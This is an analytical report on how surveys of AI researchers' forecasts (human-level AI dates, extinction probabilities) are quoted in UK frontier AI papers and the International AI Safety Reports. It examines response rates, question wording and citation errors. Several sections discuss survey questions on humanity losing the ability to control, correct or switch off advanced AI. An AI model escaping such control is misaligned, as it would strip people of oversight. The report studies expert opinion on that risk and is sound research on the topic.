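# AI researcher survey figures in legislative testimony and government reports

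## Which surveys do officials quote, and what did those surveys ask?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect forecasts from people who publish in the field, usually about when machines will match human abilities and how likely that is to end in catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie questioned sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered on the risk of a machine "takeover" of human affairs called it negligible. Since 2016 researchers have run much larger polls, and their figures have appeared in UK government papers, international reports on AI safety, testimony to the US Congress and debates in several parliaments.

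Officials have drawn mainly on six surveys. The results differ a good deal, despite looking similar at first, because the researchers invited different people and asked them about different events.

### Whom the researchers invited

Three of the six are the AI Impacts surveys, run by a Berkeley research group of that name with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts finds people to survey through the author lists of big conferences, which serve as a rough register of the profession because most machine learning research is published at conferences. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Of these, 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The journal version was published in 2018.

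For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted a random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences, since another survey team had the other half. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a far larger 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected 20,066 email addresses of authors from five conferences and a journal, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and heard from 2,778 people. Their 15% response rate counts only the 18,459 addresses that worked. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, almost two years after newspapers first reported its figures.

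*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used much the same method in late 2019. Its 20% response rate overstates how many people the forecasts came from. Of the 524 people who answered at least part of the survey, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, and a few more exclusions left 296.

The two other surveys recruited respondents differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They had organised or hosted the conferences, which helps explain why response rates were 49% and 65% for the conference groups but 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. They also counted anyone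 who belonged to two groups once in each, so their 170 responses come from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI concerned with human language). They advertised the survey through a mailing list, on Twitter, and with flyers and stickers at a conference. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had published enough to belong to the target group. Those 327 were about 5% of the group, but this is not a response rate in the ordinary sense because the survey had no full invitation list.

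In the table, "date" means the year by which the pooled answers give a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, roughly the point when machines can do people's work as well as people can. The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order.

| Survey | Fielded | People approached | Answers | Response rate | Date | Result on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 549 members of four groups | 170 | 31% | 2040 | Mean of 18% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
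| Grace and colleagues, first AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 1,634 authors, two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Median of 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | 2,652 authors, two conferences | 524 (296 in the forecasts) | 20% | 2060 | Median of 2% for "extremely bad" |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Open call; target group of 6,323 | 327 | About 5% of the target group | No question | 36% agree that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible |
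| AI Impacts, second survey | June–August 2022 | About 4,271 authors, two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 (2060 in the later journal paper) | Median of 5% for "extremely bad"; 5% and 10% on two extinction questions |
| Grace and colleagues, third AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | 18,459 working addresses, six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | Median of 5% for "extremely bad"; 5%, 10% and 5% on three extinction questions |

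### The question about dates

The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full question also includes an instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The forecasts are conditional on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

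Müller and Bostrom had used a less demanding definition, a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about an intermediate standard, machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2040 date from the earliest survey and the 2061 date from the 2016 survey are therefore estimates for different events. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a less demanding definition should produce an earlier date.

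The headline dates from the AI Impacts surveys come from averaging respondents' forecasts, not from the median respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every future year, then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the curve of respondent i, the group forecast is F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t), and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Changing the method moved the date only slightly, from 2061 to 2058, when Zhang and colleagues reworked the 2016 answers by taking medians of the curves' parameters.

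Question wording affects the forecasts far more. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task, while the other half gave the probability for fixed numbers of years ahead. The first group's forecast put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A separate set of 774 people answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their forecast was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task by 2047 would need another 69 years to do every job, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Quoting 2047 alone leaves out the survey's other answer to nearly the same question.

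### The questions about extinction

The AI Impacts surveys include two types of question about catastrophe. In the older type, respondents assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but answers varied widely. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance. By 2023, the share giving it at least a 10% chance had fallen to 38%.

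Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that she added more explicit questions because "extremely bad" is vague. The first variant asks how probable it is that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", so it asks about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or switch off advanced AI systems. The third, new in 2023, asks about AI advances in general and adds "within the next 100 years". Each respondent who reached this part in 2023 saw one variant, chosen at random.

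| Question variant | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median | 2023: share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162; 10% | 661; 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not in the survey | 655; 5% | 41% |

The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is odd, because that is one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction at all, for which the median is 5%. Grace suggested in 2022 that the difference might come from different people receiving the two questions, with the median close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The larger 2023 sample bears this out. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. The two groups in 2023 answered almost identically, with 47% saying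 10% or more to the general question and 51% to the question about loss of control. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten.

The 2023 paper's abstract says "at least a 10% chance", but a sentence in the body says "greater than 10%" for the same shares of respondents. Only the first can be right, because if the median answer is exactly 10%, a majority can't have answered above 10%.

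The other surveys measure different things. Michael and colleagues asked whether it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Their 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably agree. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull up. It also combines groups whose means differed, from 24% among the conference-goers interested in general AI to 8% among the most-cited authors. The 18% cannot be compared with the medians of the later surveys to show that researchers have become much less worried since 2013, although the comparison gives that impression.

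### Objections and replies

The 2022 loss-of-control figure soon became the slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin attacked Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari for spreading untrue claims of this kind, and pointed to an essay in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checks the slogan. One weakness of the figure is that only 162 people answered the question.

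Grace replies to complaints about small groups in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She writes that respondents did not skip the extinction questions; the software gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, so a smaller group is still a fair sample of everyone who took part. She is right about random selection, and a random group of 162 gives a percentage accurate to within about eight points, which is good enough for a rough statement about the respondents. But her defence is much weaker for the 2022 survey, which produced the slogan, than for the 2023 survey, which her figures describe. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three variants of the extinction question. In 2022, only 311 of 738 people answered either of the two variants then in use, and 73% of respondents finished the survey.

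Randomisation also does not correct for non-response bias, which occurs when the people who never replied hold different views from those who did. AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal for this type of survey, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate was about 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited. To reduce this bias, the group described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid participants, and sent repeated reminders.

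Its best evidence is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction as the whole sample, so that number cannot come from worried enthusiasts. This comparison is less useful for detecting the opposite error, in which researchers who find the subject silly decline to take part.

At least one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take the survey after seeing the questions. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". (Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power.) In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left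 without answering anything. If all of them would have given "extremely bad" a probability below 5%, the median would have fallen just below 5%, but that is about the most unfavorable assumption possible for the survey's result.

Dietterich objects in particular that respondents had to assume human-level machine intelligence would arrive, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair objection to the older question, whose 5% figure is conditional on that arrival and loses its meaning when quoted without the condition. It does not apply to the explicit extinction variants, which contain no such assumption and gave similar medians. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part. He told Scientific American that the survey invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Only the loss-of-control variant gives a cause, and even that one leaves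 the mechanism open. Grace answers that it matters whether most researchers think the risk is real, and that there should be at least one survey on the question.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a different criticism, that the list of venues omits the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations. The data partly support this, since researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But those who did respond held similar views to the whole group. Some 59% of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

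Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. AI Impacts replies that such work is easy to fund, so nobody has much reason to please a donor.

It is harder to tell whether "5%" means anything precise. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other rare events. They argue that AI researchers are more used to numbers. In the FAQ, Grace adds that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. That seems right about the people who wrote 5%, but it does not show that they forecast well, and she does not claim it does. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates. She also concedes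 that summarising the answers as "risk of extinction" can mislead, because the question also covers severe disempowerment, which many respondents may have had in mind.

### Newer surveys

Officials can choose from several more recent figures. One comes from a University College London team that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of the 3,718 coded answers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. She presents this as a corrective to the extinction headlines, but it is compatible with the estimates behind them, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. The newer survey looks weaker on response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4% for what appears to be the same study.

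In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. "Catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, thresholds far short of extinction. This 10% is easily confused with the 10% figure from 2022.

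The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Grace and colleagues report that in its 2022 exercise, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024 and said the results were "coming soon".

### The citation check

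Anyone who quotes a survey in a speech or report has to shorten it. To show what the shortening changed, the citation check compares the quotation with the original survey on five points: whom the researchers asked, what they asked, which statistic the quotation gives, how many people answered, and which caveats the quotation includes.

The slogan about half of AI researchers misstates or omits five details of the survey. The respondents were authors from two machine learning conferences who chose to reply, not AI researchers at large. They were asked about extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control, which the slogan turns into AI killing everyone. The median answer was 10%, so "half" is defensible only if the figure is given as "at least 10%". The slogan also omits the number who answered, 162, and the caveat Grace attached on the day she published the figure, that it was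 "weirdly" higher than the answer to the broader question.

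## How did the UK government's 2023 frontier AI papers report the surveys?

In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the British government published two papers that use surveys of AI researchers. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials wrote to support the summit, covers the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* is a companion paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers scientific advice. Both papers include survey figures for when machines might reach human level. Neither includes one for extinction, although a survey in both reference lists does.

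The discussion paper opens with a disclaimer that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government), and the annex opens with a similar one. Eight experts reviewed the discussion paper: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. Their views on AI differ. Christiano has worked for years on the danger that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, while Narayanan is known for challenging exaggerated claims about what AI can do. According to the disclaimer, the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", so listing them does not mean that they endorsed what the paper says about the surveys.

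### A 10% chance by 2035

In the discussion paper, officials consider how soon autonomous AI agents might do "most economically valuable tasks better than human experts". They cite three kinds of evidence that this could happen early: the stated aims of AI companies, surveys, and extrapolations from computing costs and research effort. They write that in some surveys of published machine learning researchers, the median respondent gives "a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035". They add that critics have faulted these surveys.

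Footnote 100 identifies three surveys: the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey. The 2016 and 2019 questions did not mention 2035. In 2016, for example, some respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead (2026, 2036 and 2056). The officials' sentence therefore depends on interpolating between the answers.

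That reading can be tested for 2016, because AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a web page with fuller results than the published paper, lists the median answer to each wording.

| Wording in 2016 | Median answer | Implied chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance that machines can do every task | 15 years (2031) | 10% or more |
| Chance that machines can do every task in 20 years | 10% (2036) | 10% or less |
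| Years until a 10% chance of full automation of labor | 50 years (2066) | Below 10% |
| Chance of full automation of labor in 20 years | 0.01% (2036) | 0.01% or less |

The statement is true for the first wording and narrowly false for the second, since a person's estimate for 2035 cannot exceed their estimate for 2036. It is far from true for the last two wordings, which AI Impacts used after asking respondents about the automation of particular jobs. At 20 years, the medians for two questions that should have similar answers differed by a factor of a thousand.

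Officials could have avoided the difficulty with the first two wordings by citing the group forecast. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves for machines that can do every task, and the average reaches 10% in 2025, nine years after the survey. The average is higher than the median because a few confident respondents can raise it. If one respondent in ten were certain that machines would be able to do every task by 2025 and the other nine ruled it out, the average would be 10% and the median would be zero.

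The other two surveys are harder to check. Zhang and colleagues state a 50% date of 2060 but show the 10% date only on a graph. Their group curve comes close to describing a "median respondent" because they built it from the median of each parameter across the respondents' individual curves. The AI Impacts results page for 2022 gives a 50% date but no 10% date, though anyone can download the anonymised answers and calculate one. The sentence about 2035 is probably close to correct, but it is hard to confirm from the sources in its footnote.

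The discussion paper's forecast also differs somewhat from the surveys' in its subject. The paragraph concerns agents that can do most valuable tasks, whereas the AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task. The paper's glossary has no entry for "human-level machine intelligence". A forecast for every task should, if anything, understate the chance of machines doing most tasks, so the officials are cautious on this point. However, their agents have to outperform human experts, while Zhang and colleagues asked only about outperforming the median person paid to do a task.

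The choice of a 10% date probably affects readers more than any of this. The three surveys are best known for their 50% dates, which fall between 2059 and 2061. A government preparing for risks has good reason to look at the early end of a forecast, since a 10% chance of something as disruptive as human-level AI within twelve years is worth planning for. But someone who reads only the discussion paper would not know that the surveys' 50% dates are about 25 years later than the median researcher's 10% date of 2035.

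### The respondents in footnote 100

Officials gave the number of respondents and the response rate for each survey, but several of these figures do not match the original surveys.

| Survey | Respondents in the footnote | Respondents in the original | Rate in the footnote | Rate in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 406 | 352 | 20% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 524, of whom 296 entered the forecasts | 20% | 20%, based on the 524 |
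| AI Impacts, 2022 | 734 | 738, some of them partial | 17% | 17% |

The figure of 406 appears elsewhere in the 2016 survey's paper. To look for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues collected demographic details on 406 respondents and 399 people who had not replied. They do not explain why these 406 respondents outnumber the 352 they report as having responded, but the larger figure may include people who began the survey and gave up. A count of 406 out of the 1,634 people invited would be a response rate of 25%, so the footnote combines a count from one part of the paper with a rate from another.

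Both numbers are too high for the officials' claim because some respondents were asked about full automation instead of being asked the direct question. In one chart, Grace and colleagues group the direct forecasts by respondents' citation counts, and the four groups total 224 people. A few more may have answered without appearing in that chart, but the 2016 survey's contribution to the sentence about 2035 came from a sample much nearer 224 than 406.

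For the 2019 survey, officials gave the more relevant count, the 296 respondents whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues analysed, but paired it with the response rate for all 524 respondents. The 296 were 11% of the 2,652 people contacted, and the curve for human-level machine intelligence came from 289 of them. A reader of the footnote would conclude that the 2019 survey had a better response rate than the 2022 one, which officials single out for its low rate of 17%. If only people who supplied usable forecasts are counted, the 2019 rate may well have been lower.

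The third discrepancy is trivial. On its results page, AI Impacts reports 738 responses and does not mention 734. Data cleaning might have removed four responses, and the response rate rounds to 17% either way.

Officials also write that the first two surveys looked for response bias and "did not find evidence of significant bias", though some might remain in unmeasured variables. This is a fair summary of the researchers' own conclusions. Grace and colleagues described the differences between respondents and non-respondents as small, and Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias". But the statement is wrong if "significant" means statistically significant. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500, and 5% of them were women, compared with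 10%. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. In 2019, respondents again had weaker publication records than non-respondents, and more of them worked in universities.

In both surveys, senior people were less likely to respond. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's forecast.

Officials apply the criticism to all three surveys in the main text but only to the 2022 survey in the footnote. They name no critic and give no reference, so readers have only the response rate by which to judge the criticism.

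### The 2016 forecasts as a track record

Officials also draw on the 2016 survey when they write in the discussion paper that AI has recently advanced much further than experts forecast in many fields but fallen short of their forecasts in others. Footnote 68 cites a 2023 exercise that scored the 2016 forecasts. This is relevant to the 2035 figure because a forecast deserves more weight if the forecasters have been accurate before.

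Zhang and colleagues had already partly checked the 2016 forecasts. Respondents had estimated when AI would reach various milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and their answers implied that AI would reach about four of them by January 2022. It reached two. A program beat top human poker players in July 2019, about two years before the date by which respondents had given this an even chance, and another passed the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, more than thirteen years before the corresponding date.

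The respondents expected more milestones to be reached than actually were, and they expected the ones that were reached to take longer than they did. This fits both halves of the officials' sentence, but two milestones are far too few to justify moving the 2035 date in either direction. The count also stops before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it misses much of the progress in language models that the discussion paper is about.

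### "Many, if not most, other researchers"

A few lines after the 2035 figure, officials write that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and "do not agree that it is a concern". This is a claim about how many people hold a view, so it needs a count. Footnote 102 cites the survey of natural language processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, and a 2022 opinion piece by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*.

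Michael and colleagues did not ask when human-level AI would arrive, so their survey does not support the part of the claim about twenty years. It is more relevant to whether researchers are concerned. Respondents split "almost exactly in half" on questions about the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability. An even split is enough to support "many" but not "most". Only 36% agreed with the survey's statement about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, but a person can doubt that scenario and still find human-level AI a concern. All of these answers come from researchers in a single branch of AI.

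Marcus is a prominent sceptic and may be right about the timing, but his opinion piece is not evidence of how many researchers agree with him.

The claim about timing is probably correct as a description of researchers before 2023, but its footnote cites the wrong source. Officials had already cited better evidence two footnotes earlier, in the surveys behind the 2035 sentence. Those surveys all put the 50% date well beyond 2043, twenty years after the paper came out. In the plain medians that AI Impacts published for 2016, respondents who named a year gave even odds 40 years ahead, in 2056, while those who gave a probability for 2056 put it at 30%. In that survey, at least, most respondents to the direct question did not expect human-level machines within the officials' twenty years.

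If the footnote were corrected, though, the word "other" would have to be removed. Officials describe survey respondents who see a 10% chance by 2035 and other researchers who don't expect it for twenty years. In the surveys, the same group holds both opinions. Someone who puts the chance at 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2060 takes the early date seriously but doesn't expect it. Researchers do disagree with one another, but in these two sentences officials presented the uncertainty within each researcher's forecast as disagreement between researchers.

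### Extinction and loss of control

In the discussion paper's long section on loss of control, officials again describe two sides. They write that many experts think it is very unlikely, while many others are concerned that it is "a real possibility" and "could be permanent and catastrophic". They give no number for either side.

Footnote 248 cites one source for the sceptics, an essay by the researchers Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. For the worried side, footnote 249 relies on the standing of the people who hold that view. It describes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time, then quotes the one-sentence statement of 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement's signatories included the chief executives of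 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI. Bengio, whom the discussion paper cites as evidence, also reviewed it.

The statement shows that well-informed people are worried. It contains no probability, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it because they believe even a small chance of it deserves attention. The list of signatories also can't show what share of researchers would have declined to sign.

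The 2022 survey included a question on exactly this subject, extinction through loss of control, and the median answer was 10%. Officials knew of the survey, since it is one of the three in footnote 100, and AI Impacts lists the extinction questions under their own heading on the results page.

The discussion paper does give percentages from other surveys. It cites an Ofcom finding that 30% of British adults who go online are unsure whether information is true or do not consider the question, and a Deloitte poll in which 43% of generative AI users believed the technology always produces factually correct answers.

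The government gave no reason for leaving the extinction figures out. It may have had doubts about the response rate, but it still used the survey in the passage on dates. Officials may also have noticed that only 162 people answered the question about control, or that newspapers had already turned the result into a slogan. Such caution would be understandable, but the survey measured the division that officials were trying to describe. Nearly half of the respondents in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and a quarter gave it no chance. Those two figures, with their caveats, would have been firmer support for "many experts" on each side than an essay and a list of famous names.

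### GO-Science's warning about surveys

In the annex, GO-Science criticises surveys before using them. It calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and can draw on too narrow a pool of experts. It says that surveys since the early 1970s have used different questions and definitions, which makes them hard to compare directly. It adds that some have had few respondents or been badly designed, and that there is "the potential for selection bias", meaning that the people sampled may differ from the group they are supposed to represent.

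This warning is franker than the half-sentence in the discussion paper and appears in the main text, but it is very general. GO-Science lists seven references for the surveys (six works, one of them listed twice) and does not say which faults apply to which. Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists was certainly small, but the main weakness of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which had 738 responses, is that a large majority of the people contacted never replied. Policymakers cannot tell from the warning which surveys to trust more. The list also omits Zhang and colleagues, on whom the discussion paper relies.

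The only source cited for all three faults is Melanie Mitchell's essay on the slogan about half of AI researchers. The 10% figure for extinction appears only once in the two papers, in the title of that essay in the annex's reference list. Readers can therefore find a criticism of the figure, but outside that title neither paper gives the figure or the survey question behind it.

### From 2040 to 2068

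Twelve paragraphs after the warning, GO-Science writes that surveys from 2011 to 2022 show "significant inter-subject variation", and that their estimates of when human-level AI reaches a 50% likelihood range from 2040 to 2068. It gives no footnote, so readers have to match the two dates with the surveys listed earlier.

The early one is easy to place. Müller and Bostrom obtained 2040 from the combined answers to their poll of 2012 and 2013.

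The most likely source of the 2068 date is Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which GO-Science listed twice, though without a footnote nobody outside GO-Science can be sure. The AI Impacts surveys gave earlier dates, 2061 and 2059. The reference list also includes a 2011 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, but AI Impacts observed in 2016 that the comparable 50% dates in all the earlier surveys it knew of fell between 2035 and 2050.

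The range is a reasonable summary of the literature. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys and found that most of the group estimates made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070, which is almost the same range. However, GO-Science compares the estimates directly, just after explaining why such estimates are hard to compare. The 2040 date uses a less demanding definition of human-level AI than the AI Impacts dates do. Part of the gap between 2040 and 2068 therefore comes from differences in the questions, but readers will naturally take all of it for uncertainty about the future.

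The upper end would also be much later if the range included the surveys' less quoted answers. In the 2016 survey, the group forecast for full automation of labor reached 50% in 2138, 122 years later. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed participants from 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. The 50% date for these 49 people had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance.

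GO-Science was right to mention variation between individuals, which is much wider than the range suggests. Each date in the range is the middle of a whole group's opinion. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with first degrees from Asia forecast even odds by 2046, 30 years after the survey, while those with first degrees from North America forecast even odds by 2090, after 74 years. That 44-year gap within one survey is larger than the annex's 28-year range across a decade of surveys.

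The next sentence of the annex has a similar problem with definitions. GO-Science writes that some public surveys and prediction platforms put AGI "much sooner". Its example of a platform forecast is from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and is for the first "weakly general" AI system. People should expect a weaker system sooner, so an earlier date need not mean that Metaculus users are more optimistic than the researchers.

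### GO-Science's own consultation

GO-Science also consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Their estimates of when the first AGI would arrive ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts did not think it was possible at all.

In a note to this passage, GO-Science accurately says that the estimate "does not reflect a large survey" and that it makes "no claim of a statistically representative sample". The annex thanks 50 people by name, seven of whom worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. A few paragraphs earlier, GO-Science says that many experts who predict that AGI will arrive soon have a commercial interest in saying so, because powerful-sounding technology attracts investors and users. The annex does not show which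 of the consulted experts gave which date, so readers cannot tell which answers that warning applies to.

The consultation is still useful because, unlike the survey range, it preserves the answer "never". The AI Impacts method fits every respondent's answers to a curve that eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot properly represent the view that human-level AI may never come. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method.

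### "Many experts" and existential risk

GO-Science discusses existential risk without using numbers from surveys or from its own experts. The annex defines existential risk as a risk of "human extinction or societal collapse", whereas the surveys' wording pairs extinction with a permanent and severe loss of human power. These definitions differ because a society might recover from a collapse, and people could lose control of their future without one.

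GO-Science concludes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but adds that many experts consider the likelihood very low and see few plausible ways for it to happen. The executive summary uses the phrase "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the annex's scale of probability words. Neither passage cites a source for the claim about many experts. The claim may summarise the consultation, in which case the limits that GO-Science admitted for the dates would also apply to it, but GO-Science attached that note only to the dates.

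In the online version, the footnote numbers around this passage, from about 79 to 119, are one higher than the matching entries in the reference list. The footnote on experts worried about distraction from more immediate risks therefore leads to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but the intended source is evidently the Bender and Hanna essay one line above. Mitchell's essay is also cited a second time, among the references for calls on governments to treat existential risk as a global priority. That is an odd place for it, because the essay criticises the best-known statistic in favour of such calls.

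### After October 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented the government's analysis in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. He used the same evidence on extinction as the discussion paper. He described a complete loss of control as an extreme and very unlikely case, quoted the 2023 extinction statement, and said some experts think it will never happen. He did not cite a survey figure.

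That same month, AI Impacts was collecting answers for its third survey, so neither paper could have included the results. The government updated both papers online on 28 April 2025, more than a year after newspapers had reported those results. Neither updated paper includes an AI Impacts survey newer than the one from 2022. Footnote 100 still lists 406 respondents for the 2016 survey, and the range from 2040 to 2068 still has no source.

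## What do the international AI safety reports take from the surveys?

The International AI Safety Report is a series in which independent experts summarise research on AI risks for governments. It grew out of the summit for which British officials wrote their frontier AI papers, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed one of those papers. The first edition cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey for a claim about how soon advanced AI might arrive, but gives no figure from it. The survey also asked about extinction through loss of control. On that subject, the 2024 and 2025 editions describe expert disagreement without giving figures.

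### How the experts write the reports

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations (UN) agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Bengio to produce it and provided a secretariat within its AI Safety Institute. An interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 after about six months' work by 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. In February 2026, Bengio and 91 co-authors (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed.

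A writing group drafts each report, and an advisory panel, with one nominee from each participating country and international organisation, comments on the draft. For the interim report, the panel also helped set the scope. The writers have full discretion over the content and recommend no policies. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the content. In 2024, panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have their objections printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a "significant omission".

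Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but the reviewers of the January 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and civil society groups. The British government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That claim is too strong if "influence" includes comments on drafts. Several panel members worked for governments, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and the same page says the writers incorporated feedback where they thought it necessary.

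The safety reports' team knew the AI Impacts surveys well. Grace and colleagues thank Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two editions, for help with their 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a senior adviser to both editions, declined to take that survey after seeing the questions.

### A claim about timing

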